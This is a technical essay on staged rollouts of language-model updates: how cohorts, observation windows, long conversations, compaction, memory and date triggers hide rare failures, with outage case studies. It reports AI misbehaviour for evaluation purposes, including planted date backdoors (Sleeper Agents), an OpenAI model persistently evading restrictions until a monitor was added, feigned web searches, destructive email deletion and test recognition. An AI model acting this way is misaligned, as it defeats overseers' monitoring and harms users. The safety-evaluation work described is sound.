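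*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach for tests that replay old conversations through a new model. Researchers would oversample conversations that seem likely to produce a failure, then correct for the skewed selection. The paper warns that even this approach could fail if a new capability creates risks that the old conversations don't bring out.

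Neither reweighting nor stratification can supply data from a group that is absent. In the reweighting formula, an absent group has zero failures and zero requests, so its failure rate is 0/0, which is undefined. Analysts sometimes drop such a group and average the rest. This assumes that the missing users resemble the others, but the team needs to find out whether they do.

The five affected organisations in the example supply 0.01% of all traffic. If none of them is in the cohort, the rollout could show no failures and the full release could still cause 10,000 a day. The team must recruit one of these organisations, recreate its configuration in a test, or accept that it has no evidence about this context.

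### How use changes as the rollout expands

Even a cohort that matches today's users may not match next month's. Claude Code users allow more autonomy as they gain experience, while a growing product attracts beginners. These two changes can partly cancel out in an average. Anthropic found that the median turn length stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, so a team that watched only the median could easily miss a change among its heaviest users.

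A developer can also put an existing model into a new product. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 29 September it added an appendix about dots, a product made up of always-on agents powered by the same model. A cohort drawn from the products the original card covered would have included no traffic from dots. The model's earlier record with chat users would be poor evidence about agents that run all the time.

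New tools, world events and seasonal habits can also change traffic, and Williams and colleagues list all three as limits on forecasts from past conversations. Before each expansion, a team can check which languages, tools, permissions and types of customer will appear for the first time, because failures that depend on one of these cannot appear in earlier stages.

### Evidence that the mix sometimes matters less

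The replay study by Williams and colleagues suggests that ordinary changes in traffic can have a modest effect. They took old ChatGPT conversations, generated the next reply with a new model, and used the results to predict how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. A prediction could be wrong because the new model's users had different conversations from the old model's users, or because the simulation differed from the real service.

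To separate two sources of error for GPT-5.4, the researchers had it reply to conversations from both GPT-5.2's period of use and its own. The difference between the two sets of simulated replies measured the effect of changing traffic. The researchers also compared the simulated replies from GPT-5.4's own period with its behaviour in the real service, which measured the effect of imperfect simulation. The two errors could be in opposite directions and partly cancel.

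The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool for arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, a 21-fold difference. Imperfect simulation seems to have caused most of the error. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any of the 20 categories would have been about 2.5-fold.

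The old, volunteered conversations in WildChat worked fairly well as a substitute for recent traffic. Across three models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations. A team that wants a rough estimate of a common chat failure may therefore not need a cohort that closely matches the public.

Their other comparison gives more reason for caution. They compared how much misbehaviour rates varied from week to week while the same model was in use with how much the rates changed from one model to the next. The median week-to-week variation was larger than the median change between models, but among the largest changes, those between models were greater.

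Some of this weekly variation may have come from OpenAI's changes to system prompts and other adjustments during the deployments, rather than from users. Comparing the update with a control group from the same week accounts for this variation, whatever its cause, but can't show how the update will behave with a different mix of users next month.

The 2.5-fold figure applies to a fairly small change, from most ordinary ChatGPT traffic under one model to the same kind of traffic under its successor. It doesn't measure the difference between employees and the public, or between English speakers and everyone else. All the models were from the GPT-5 series, and the conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't establish that the method would still work after a sudden jump in a model's capabilities.

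The researchers also used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out conversations from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding tool Codex, as well as Temporary Chats and conversations with file attachments. The 2.5-fold result therefore provides little evidence about the enterprise settings, connected tools and broad permissions that can trigger the rare failures a small cohort is most likely to miss.

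## Setting the observation window for failures that appear late

A staged rollout can include the right users and still miss a failure because the team stops watching too soon. Published advice on how long to watch ranges from minutes to a month, but a team can't choose a sensible window until it knows why the failure takes time to appear. A model that stops following its instructions after 100 messages can fail in one afternoon, while one that slowly adapts to one person's opinions may take weeks to do so, even if that person sends only a few messages a day.

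### Five clocks

A late failure can depend on the number of turns in a conversation, the hours an agent has been working, how long a session sits idle, how much context or memory the system has accumulated, or how many days one person has used the model. Two calendar weeks can be a long observation window by one of these measures and a very short one by another.

Agents sometimes drift over long runs. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents and attributes 56 to behaviour drifting over repeated interaction. In one, a Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks while customers kept talking it into discounts and free goods. It eventually set prices to zero, and the business went broke. An observer on the first day might have seen only a generous discount. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), most models did extremely well on single-turn benchmarks, but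 many drifted from their goals when a long context pushed them elsewhere.

Accumulated context matters because an agent can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a session gets too long, the software replaces older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. No model broke the rule while it was still visible. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of cases, ranging from 0% to 59% by model. The violations were concentrated in cases where the summary had dropped the rule.

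Length alone did not explain the result. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in a long conversation without compaction, but broke it 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary that left the rule out. Chen used very short summaries, and longer ones kept the rule more often, so the 30% is not an estimate for ordinary products. Still, a team can't learn about this failure from a session that ends before compaction.

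The software developer Simon Willison (2026) published a user's account of what seems to be the same problem. Summer Yue told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete but not to act until she approved. This worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, the instruction to wait was lost, and the agent began deleting emails. If this one user's diagnosis is right, the failure was triggered by the amount of material and had little to do with the number of days that passed.

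Memory can also carry over between conversations. *PersistBench* (2026) compares models' answers with and without stored facts about the user. Removing the memories substantially reduced sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, although a failure rate of about 30% remained. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) drew on two weeks of use by 38 students and found that accumulated context often increased sycophancy. A new test account starts with no such history.

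Sometimes the change happens in the user, and someone who reads only the model's replies could miss it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with an AI talked to it every other day. Compared with users of the neutral AI, users of the sycophantic one became more inclined to seek advice from it relative to friends and family, a shift that appeared early and persisted. Their feeling that the AI understood them kept growing, even though the software erased the chat history after every conversation.

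### What happens after the team stops watching

If a user has had no failure by the last day of the window, the team knows only that any failure would come later. Statisticians call this right censoring.

A team that wants to rule out rare, late failures needs to watch many users for a long time. Watching 10,000 users for one day supplies 10,000 user-days of data but cannot reveal a failure that first appears on day 31. One user watched for three months can reveal it, though a single user is very weak evidence about how common the failure is. If nothing goes wrong for that user, the 95% upper bound on the share of users who would have the failure is still 95%.

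User-days are interchangeable only if the risk of failure stays constant over time. The usual measure of this risk is the hazard, which *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) defines for conversations as the risk that a conversation fails at a given round if it has not failed already. If one user in 10,000 fails each day, 10,000 users over one day and 100 users over 100 days both average about one failure. If the hazard is zero for the first 30 days and one in 10,000 per day afterwards, the large group has no failures, while the small group still averages about 0.7.

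Users who join at different times need a calculation that allows for their different lengths of use. The Kaplan–Meier estimate does this by combining the risk in each period among the people the team was still watching:

share without a failure = ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ),

where *d*ᵢ is the number of failures in period *i* and *n*ᵢ is the number of users at risk. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies it to conversations of up to ten turns. A conversation fails at the first turn whose safety score falls below a threshold, and one that stays safe through turn ten counts as censored.

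Suppose a canary has 1,000 users and ten of them fail during their first week. Half of the other 990 joined late, so the team has watched them for only one week. Ten of the remaining 495 fail in their second week. Dividing 20 failures by 1,000 users gives a two-week failure rate of 2%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 1 − 0.99 × (485/495), or 3%, because the team watched only 495 users into a second week.

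The estimate assumes that people who drop out of observation have the same risk as those who stay. If users leave because the model has become worse, the estimate will be too low. It also stops at day 14, and extending it further requires an assumption about what happens after that.

### How many late failures a window can show

Let *N* be the number of users in the cohort and *p* the probability that a user would eventually have the failure. Let *F*(*W*) be the share of these failures that begin by time *W*. If everyone joins at the start and the team watches for a time *W*, then

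expected failures in the window = *N* × *p* × *F*(*W*).

With 10,000 users and a failure that eventually affects one in 1,000, ten users would have it sooner or later. How many of them a 14-day window can show depends on when the failure begins:

| When the failure begins | Share visible | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always by day 14 | 100% | 10 | Over 99.9% |
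| Evenly over 60 days, everyone joins on the first day | 23% | 2.3 | 90% |
| Evenly over 60 days, users join evenly during the window | 12% | 1.2 | 69% |
| Always after day 30 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

In the second row, the visible share is 14/60. In the third row, someone who joins on the first day gets 14 days of observation and someone who joins on the last day gets almost none. The average is seven days, so the visible share is 7/60.

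Adding users can compensate for a small *F*(*W*), but not when *F*(*W*) is zero. If monitoring recognises every failure, a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 3/(*p* × *F*(*W*)) users, which is about 13,000 in the second row and 26,000 in the third. If the failure always begins after day 30, a cohort of ten million users would have no failures by day 14, but 10,000 of those users would have one later.

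The same formula works when *W* is measured in turns or hours of work. The team then has to count how much of its cohort's use reaches *W*. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers 19 people whose chats showed signs of delusional thinking. They exchanged about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations, with a mean of 82 messages per conversation and a median of 14. Even among these very heavy users, half of all conversations would have ended before a failure that needs 15 messages could appear. The median alone also doesn't show how long the longest conversations were.

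When a rollout expands quickly, most users who have the update have had it only briefly. Suppose a service with ten million users expands an update from 1% to 10% to 50% of them, spending one day at each stage. By the end of the third day, five million people have had the new version, but only 100,000 have had it for all three days, so only they could have experienced a failure that takes three days of use to appear.

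### Keeping each user on one version

Sending each request at random to the old or the new version interrupts long exposure to the new one. If a fraction *q* of requests goes to the new version, the chance that it handles all *k* turns of a conversation is *q*ᵏ.

If a service routes each request at random and sends half to the new version, only one ten-turn conversation in 1,024 stays on that version throughout. If it sends a tenth, only one in ten billion does. At a million ten-turn conversations a day, that is about one every 27 years. Assigning a tenth of whole conversations to the new version would instead produce 100,000 a day.

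Mixing versions also weakens the comparison with the control group. If the new version puts a false statement into a conversation or a stored memory, the old version may repeat it on the next turn. The failure then appears in both groups, so comparing them may not reveal it.

The team therefore has to keep the right unit on one version, and the control group has to stay on the old version for just as long:

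| Clock | What the cohort needs to include | What stays on one version |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Very long conversations | The conversation |
| Hours of an agent's work | Long runs, followed to the end | The agent's whole run |
| Idle time | Sessions that people resume after a pause | The session, including after the pause |
| Context or memory | Compacted sessions and accounts with a long history | The session, or the account and its memory |
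| Days of use | The same people week after week | The user |

When several agents or employees share a memory, the unit may have to be the whole team or organisation, which leaves fewer independent units.

### What happens in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but give an answer that violated the safeguards after many messages over a long period.

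In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) later measured this kind of decline in three open-weight models, using two harmful requests. A second copy of each model played a user who never gave up, and an automated classifier labelled the replies as safe or unsafe. The first reply was safe 85–100% of the time, the sixth 38–61%, and the fifty-first 15–44%. Later in the conversations, the simulated user's messages tended to become milder while the model's replies kept getting less safe, which suggests that the earlier messages still had an effect.

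Few real users are that persistent, so these rates do not predict failure rates in a canary release. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm from using chatbots. It gave newer models part of a conversation and scored the next reply. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% of the time when they also received 350 earlier messages.

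With GPT-5.4, another 100 messages of history increased delusional replies by about four percentage points but had no clear effect on sycophancy or on how often the model helped someone do harm. Moore and colleagues chose conversations that had already gone badly and replayed histories written mostly by older models, so their figures are useful for comparing short and long histories but not for estimating the rate of harm among ordinary users.

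Some multi-turn failures appear almost immediately. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 three-turn conversations in which a user declares an intention to treat themselves. Of the 2,915 conversations with a safe first reply, 1,565 became unsafe at the second reply and 224 at the third. The hazard, meaning the share of still-safe conversations that became unsafe at a given turn, fell from 54% to 17%. A two-turn window would have caught 87% of the failures that followed a safe first reply. A team that tested only first replies could easily confuse this pattern with the opposite one, in which nothing fails until day 30.

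Long conversations can also reduce the quality of ordinary work. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks either in one complete instruction or in pieces over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because models misunderstand what users want, not because they lose the ability to do the task. They report that a method for correcting the misunderstanding recovers much of the loss. Users get worse answers under either explanation, but the cause affects which fix to choose.

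These experiments all compare different points in a conversation or different ways of presenting a task. None of them compares an update with the version it replaces. If both versions decline equally after 50 turns, a canary will show no difference, however serious the decline.

OpenAI has since claimed, according to The Decoder, that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in long, challenging conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. If that means the rate of safe responses rose by half, it can't have been above 67% before the update. In that case, the two figures must come from tests of very different difficulty. Neither figure can replace a canary's own record of long conversations.

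### A limited preview that found the problem

In February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of people in 169 countries access to a new chatbot in its Bing search engine. After one week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or respond in a tone the company had not intended. Some testers had chatted for two hours.

Microsoft soon limited sessions to five turns. It said that most people found what they needed within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. In a later post, Microsoft explained that it would not typically find such long sessions in internal testing, and that the preview existed to find unusual uses.

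A week of preview was long enough to reveal the failure because it depended on the number of turns in a conversation. Long sessions were rare, but a determined user can reach 15 questions in one evening. The five-turn limit protected users, but it also cut off every conversation at turn five. If Microsoft had tested an improved model under that limit, it could not have learned whether long sessions were safe again.

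### A bug that needed an hour's pause

The bug that made Claude Code forgetful depended on how long a session had been idle. Anthropic released the faulty change on 26 March 2026 to speed up sessions that users resumed after a break. Its servers cache recently processed text, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. After a period of inactivity, the text leaves the cache and the servers have to process the session again. To reduce that processing, the software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour.

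The software instead deleted older reasoning on every later turn and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed odd tool choices. The deletions also kept the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster.

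The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One changed how messages queued on internal servers. The other changed how the tool displayed Claude's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

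Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after release. It had also lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on 4 March, so complaints about two different problems overlapped. At first the company found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an outside audit of 6,852 session files by Stella Laurenzo, who found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. Reviewers can detect such a change in logs of whole sessions even when no single reply looks wrong, but they can't tell from her audit how much of the change this bug caused.

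Anthropic's account does not mention a canary stage for the March change. The case shows how a failure with a late trigger can get past reviews and tests, but it is not an example of a failed canary.

Some users encountered the trigger more often than others. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but Willison, commenting on Anthropic's account, counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in new ones. If a canary had included users like him and kept each session on one version for a few days, the trigger would have occurred many times. To notice the failure, the team would probably still have had to compare resumed sessions in the canary with resumed sessions in the control group, because including new sessions would have diluted the difference.

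After the incident, Anthropic promised to have more employees use the exact public build. It also tested its automated code reviewer on the faulty change and found that Claude Opus 4.7 caught the bug when it could see all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic is now giving the reviewer access to more code.

For any change that might make the model less capable, Anthropic will add a broader set of evaluations, a gradual rollout and a soak period, during which it watches the change before releasing it further. These are sensible remedies, but a soak period made up of short automated sessions would have missed this bug however long it lasted. The rule also depends on someone recognising the risk. Anthropic had intended the March change as an efficiency improvement, so its engineers might not have applied the rule to it.

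### A model that worked for hours

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a different kind of late failure in a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model took unwanted actions that the existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

The problem came partly from the model's persistence. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it took about an hour to find one, so a test of a few minutes would have missed it. Some sequences of actions led to a result nobody would have approved, even though each step looked acceptable by itself.

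OpenAI turned the incidents into new evaluations. It had also found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, so it trained the model to retain them. A new monitor reviews the whole run for signs that the model is evading a limit, and can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

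This is good evidence that limited use can reveal failures that evaluations miss. Long runs took place, people were watching, and the company stopped before giving the model to more users. But OpenAI did not publish the number or length of the runs, so nobody outside the company can estimate how likely such a trial is to find the next failure. The weeks without a serious case are also a censored result. They are encouraging evidence about runs as long as those employees have tried, but much weaker evidence about runs several times longer.

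### Choosing a window when the delay is unknown

A team rarely knows *F*(*W*) in advance, but it often knows some of the thresholds in its own software, such as the length at which compaction starts, the time after which a cache expires and the point at which the system writes a new memory. The one-hour limit in Claude Code, for example, was part of the change itself. Before choosing a number of days, the team can list these thresholds and check that enough sessions in the cohort will cross each one.

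For failures that take longer to appear, developers should keep observing the first cohort after the rollout expands, because its members will always have used the update longest. Waiting 60 days before every expansion would be impractical for a developer that releases a new version every two weeks. Continued observation protects users less than waiting would, since everyone may already have the update when a failure appears on day 40, but it can still reveal the failure before most users reach their own day 40.

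Frequent releases also make delayed failures harder to detect and trace. If a failure needs 30 days on a single version and the developer replaces the version every 14 days, nobody will experience it. If the cause is a memory system that carries over between versions, the failure can still appear after 30 days, during the third version's rollout. Comparing the third version with the second may show no difference because both use the same damaged memories. Keeping a group of users on the software from before the original change would make the cause much easier to find.

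A canary report can give the exposure on each clock, such as the time before a session is resumed, as well as the number of days. "Fourteen days without a failure" might describe a cohort in which nobody resumed an old session. If a report lists 2,000 sessions that were resumed after more than an hour and had no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5 failures per 1,000 such sessions. This bound assumes that the sessions are independent and that monitoring would have recognised the failure. If the report lists no sessions resumed after a week, the team knows it has no evidence about them.

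## Preparing for dates and shared events that trigger every copy at once

When a failure depends on how long someone has used the new version, the first users reach it before everyone else and can give warning. A failure triggered by a date, such as 1 January, comes without that warning because it affects users at the same moment, whether they got the update that morning or six weeks earlier.

### Why a bigger cohort doesn't help

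Suppose an update makes the example service fail on 1% of requests on 1 January and on no other day. At 100 million requests a day, that is one million failures, but a canary run on any other day would see none of them. Averaged over the year's 36.5 billion requests, the failure rate is one in 36,500. At that rate, the formula for independent requests predicts about 27 failures in the canary's first million requests, which makes discovery seem certain.

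A randomly chosen first day has a one in 365 chance of being 1 January. If it is, the cohort has about 10,000 failures, and otherwise it has none. The average is still 27, but a team runs the canary only once and will almost certainly see no failures. A cohort ten times larger would have about 100,000 failures on 1 January, but the chance of seeing any would still be 0.27%.

Only a longer window raises that chance. If the start date is random, a window of *W* days includes a given annual date with probability *W*/365, which is 3.8% for 14 days. This is the factor *t* in the formula for prevention, so the chance of prevention can't exceed it. For other dates, the chances are:

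| Date | How often | In a 3-day rollout | In a 14-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last day of a month | 12 times a year | 10% | 46% |
| Last day of a quarter | 4 times a year | 3.3% | 15% |
| Clock change | Twice a year, where clocks change | 1.6% | 7.7% |
| 1 January | Once a year | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Leap day | Usually once in four years | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Teams don't choose start dates at random, and their habits can make coverage worse. If a team starts no rollouts in the two weeks up to and including New Year's Day, a 14-day window will never contain 1 January. Teams can also choose start dates that improve coverage. Waiting up to 17 days is enough to put a month end inside a 14-day window, which is a reasonable delay for a model that prepares invoices or payrolls. It isn't reasonable to delay a rollout until leap day, which may be years away.

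Elections and other news are harder to plan for. A team may know the date of an election, but not the result or what people will ask about it. Then, within a few hours, users all start asking about something that happened after the model's training.

### Two outages in conventional software

Microsoft's cloud service Azure failed on a predictable date, the leap day of 29 February 2012. According to Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* (2012), a small program inside each new virtual machine created a security certificate valid for one year and calculated its expiry date by adding one to the year. On the leap day this gave 29 February 2013, which doesn't exist, so the program stopped and the machine never finished starting.

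Each server waited 25 minutes before restarting the virtual machine. After three failures, the software classified the server's hardware as faulty and moved its virtual machines to other servers, where any new certificate failed for the same reason. In each cluster of about 1,000 servers, a safety threshold eventually turned off automatic repair, which stopped the cascade. Virtual machines that were already running and didn't need a new certificate could keep running, so the bug did not stop every application at midnight.

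Many clusters were in the middle of a rollout of new platform software, so they hit the bug immediately. Their alarms went off after 75 minutes, halted the updates automatically and alerted staff. The safeguards worked, but they could not have found the bug a day earlier, no matter how many clusters had the new software.

Google Cloud's outage of June 2025 began with a change to data. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). A program called Service Control checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is within the customer's permissions and quotas. On 29 May, Google added code for new quota checks and released it region by region. The faulty part ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and no such change occurred during the rollout.

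Two weeks later, on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database and spread to every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, and Service Control crashed repeatedly around the world. Google had released the code in stages but not the data that triggered the fault. The staged rollout hadn't exposed the fault because the faulty path had not run in any region.

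Google's engineers identified the cause within ten minutes. Within 40 minutes of the start, they had turned off that part of the system everywhere, using a switch they had built in. Recovery still took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one large region because restarting so many tasks overloaded a database. The outage also disabled Google's status page, which delayed its first public report by about an hour, and left some customers without their own monitoring. A shared trigger can therefore make failures harder to detect just as they begin.

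### What a date can do to a language model

A language model usually learns today's date from software that writes it into the system prompt, so the same question reaches the model in a slightly different prompt each day. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested how much this matters by changing only the date for six open models on benchmarks for knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions.

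Researchers can train a model to misbehave when it encounters a particular date or event. Zahran and colleagues cite two such experiments from 2024, *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues and *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* by Price and colleagues. The deceptive behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* persisted through safety training. These experiments are good evidence that a model can carry a hidden date trigger and that ordinary safety training may not remove it. A release team can't use them to estimate how often training creates such a trigger by accident, because the researchers planted the triggers.

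Natural date effects, which nobody trained into the model, appear to be common but mostly small. Zahran and colleagues found that changing from one plausible date to another between 2024 and 2026 switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%, about as many as changing the number of requests that the hardware processed together. Gains and losses mostly cancelled out, so accuracy typically moved by only about two percentage points. No plausible date they scored caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy relative to the baseline date, but with 96 questions per benchmark, they could have missed a small loss.

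They also searched for the most disruptive dates, allowing any year. A date in the year 3846 cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a knowledge test by 36.5 percentage points. Much of the loss in the two Llama models came from refusals, often with text questioning the date. The other four models had no significant loss at any date the search found. A few characters of date text can therefore sharply reduce a model's accuracy, but the search found large, significant losses only at dates that no current user will encounter.

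One result comes closer to a shared trigger that could matter in practice. Probes trained to flag harmful prompts from the internal activity of Llama 3.2 3B missed 2.4% of them at the original date, but 3.7–4.4% at certain dates in mid-December 2024 and mid-January. If a developer relied on such a probe, it would miss more harmful prompts on the same days for every copy of the model. The result comes from one small model, and the researchers chose the dates that changed its output most.

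*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on dates throughout 2024. The gap between a model's best and worst date averaged 2.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 7.8 on mathematics problems. These gaps exaggerate the effect of a typical date, since random variation alone would produce a noticeable difference between the best and worst dates in a year. No season or date was consistently bad. Two models were both above or both below their own yearly averages on 51% of dates, about as often as chance would predict.

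Noise from the date can slightly distort a canary comparison even when the control group is from the same day, because the old and new versions may respond to the date differently. A small gap between them on Tuesday might shrink or reverse on Wednesday. Comparing several days helps, and a large cohort with varied requests should average out much of the noise.

The evidence for serious natural date failures is weak. Most of the models tested are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found differences of up to four points in GPT-5.1, but tested it for only one week. Neither study compared an update with the version it replaced or documented a date that caused widespread harm in a public service. A team has more reason to worry about date errors in the software around the model, such as a tool that miscalculates a deadline, because this kind of error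 disabled a large service in the Azure outage.

The available accounts of how models handle events after their training are anecdotes. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user describes asking Gemini 3 about news from early 2026. The model's reasoning treated real search results as simulated and suggested that someone was testing it, although its final answers were nearly always reasonable. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, another user reports that the model took the correct date, 18 November 2025, to be in the future and edited factual work as if it were fiction. A canary that ends before an election can't show whether a model will make the same mistake about the result.

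### Moving the clock forward

The most direct precaution is to test the update before the date arrives. A team can set the date in the system prompt to 31 December, 29 February or the morning after a clock change, then give the old and new versions the same tasks. It can also test every day the new version is expected to be in service, which for six months would take about 180 runs of a short test set.

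Testing only one date per year could miss a problem. Zahran and colleagues fixed the day at 14 July and found no year from 1 to 9999 that lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than 5.2 points on the knowledge or mathematics test. Other dates they found lowered its score by 36.5 points on the knowledge test and 28.1 points on the mathematics test. Teams should therefore vary the day and month too, and check which answers change, since many can change without affecting the average score.

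Changing the date in the prompt doesn't change everything the model has learned about time. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested which year a model treats as current by asking it directly and by checking whether it continued phrases such as "In 2030 there" in the past tense or in the present or future. A date in the prompt successfully changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by verb tense in only 1.7%.

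That limitation matters less for a rollout than it might seem, because a model trained in 2026 will also have a new date in its prompt and an older sense of time from its training when 2027 arrives. A test with the date set forward reproduces that mismatch, but it can't reproduce the news, search results and user questions that will exist in 2027.

To test an agent, the team also has to change the dates in its tools. A test of leap-day invoices should use matching dates in the calendar, emails, files and database, and the tools' clocks must be set to leap day. Azure's bug was in the code that created certificates, so changing the date in a text prompt would never have triggered it. The team needs an isolated copy of the tools for this test, because changing the clock on live systems could trigger real payments or invalidate real certificates.

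A model may notice if one of the dates it receives doesn't match the others. Andon Labs, which tests agents in simulated businesses, describes a case in *You can't eval GPT5 anymore*. The simulation was set on 10 August 2026, but OpenAI had supplied a system date of 17 September 2025. GPT-5 mini's reasoning mentioned the conflict and then described the simulation as seeming simplified. Developers complained about the same practice in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. A company that uses another developer's model may be unable to run a convincing test of a future date because it doesn't control every date the model receives.

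According to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, if a model recognises a test and acts on that knowledge, its test results may not predict its behaviour in use. Unrealistic tool responses are one possible cause. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to build its scenarios from. In tests for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task measures success, the scenarios' average win rate for realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Better realism is worth having, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly in that experiment.

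In the two accounts of Gemini, the model suspected a test or a fiction even though the dates were real. A team should check for this suspicion both in ordinary use and in tests with a changed clock. If it appears in both, removing every inconsistency from the test would make the test less like the real service.

### Replaying busy dates and staggering outside changes

Some dates matter because people do different work on them. A company might ask a model to reconcile accounts, chase unpaid invoices and close the month's books on the 31st, but not on the 12th. A team can save such tasks at one month end, with permission, and give them to the next update in an isolated environment. The team can then compare the results with the old version's to see which errors are new.

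Saved tasks cover only what customers did last time. They leave out a new tax rule, a customer who joined this month and the heavy traffic that arrives when all customers close their books at once. A separate load test can reproduce the traffic, but the team has to guess its size. Saved tasks also need a consistent clock, because an invoice that was due tomorrow when the team saved it is several weeks overdue when the team replays it.

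Developers control some shared events, and the simplest precaution is to keep those events from reaching every copy at once. After its outage, Google promised to spread globally replicated data gradually, with enough time to detect problems, even when the business needs the data everywhere almost immediately. It also promised to put changes to critical programs behind switches that are off by default. Google believed such a switch would have let it catch the June fault in staging.

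AI developers can apply this rule to system prompts, tool definitions, safety policies and search indexes. A model update may pass its canary in March and fail in April, when every copy receives a new version of a payment tool. If the new version goes to 1% of sessions first, the failure can appear there while the other 99% still use the old one. The team should also deliberately trigger the new code path at the first stage. Otherwise it could release code to every region without ever having run it, as Google did.

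Staggering causes problems when different copies need the same information. If half of them have yesterday's prices, customers will get conflicting answers. An urgent security rule may be too important to delay. Developers also can't stagger news such as an election result, because they don't control when the public hears it.

Time zones stagger some dates. If a model receives each user's local date, New Year's Day reaches users in Auckland 13 hours before users in London, which may be long enough to notice a problem and turn off the affected feature. With software that uses universal time, there is no such delay between places. Azure's program used midnight in universal time, so the bug became active everywhere at once, when it was 4 p.m. on 28 February in California.

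### Keeping more than one version in service

If half of all traffic stays on an older version, a date fault that exists only in the new version can affect at most the other half. This protects against a trigger nobody has thought of, but doesn't help anyone find it in advance.

Suppose each version has a 2% chance of containing a serious New Year fault. If a service uses one version, it has a 2% chance that all its traffic is exposed to the fault. With two versions and half the traffic on each, the result depends on whether their faults are independent:

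| Arrangement | Chance that all traffic is exposed | Chance that half is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 2% | 0% |
| Two versions with independent faults | 0.04% | 3.9% |
| Two versions that share any fault | 2% | 0% |

The average share of traffic exposed is 2% in every row. Independent versions make a total failure 50 times less likely but make at least one failure almost twice as likely. That can be a good tradeoff for an essential service, such as one that supports emergency calls, because customers on the failed version can switch to the other.

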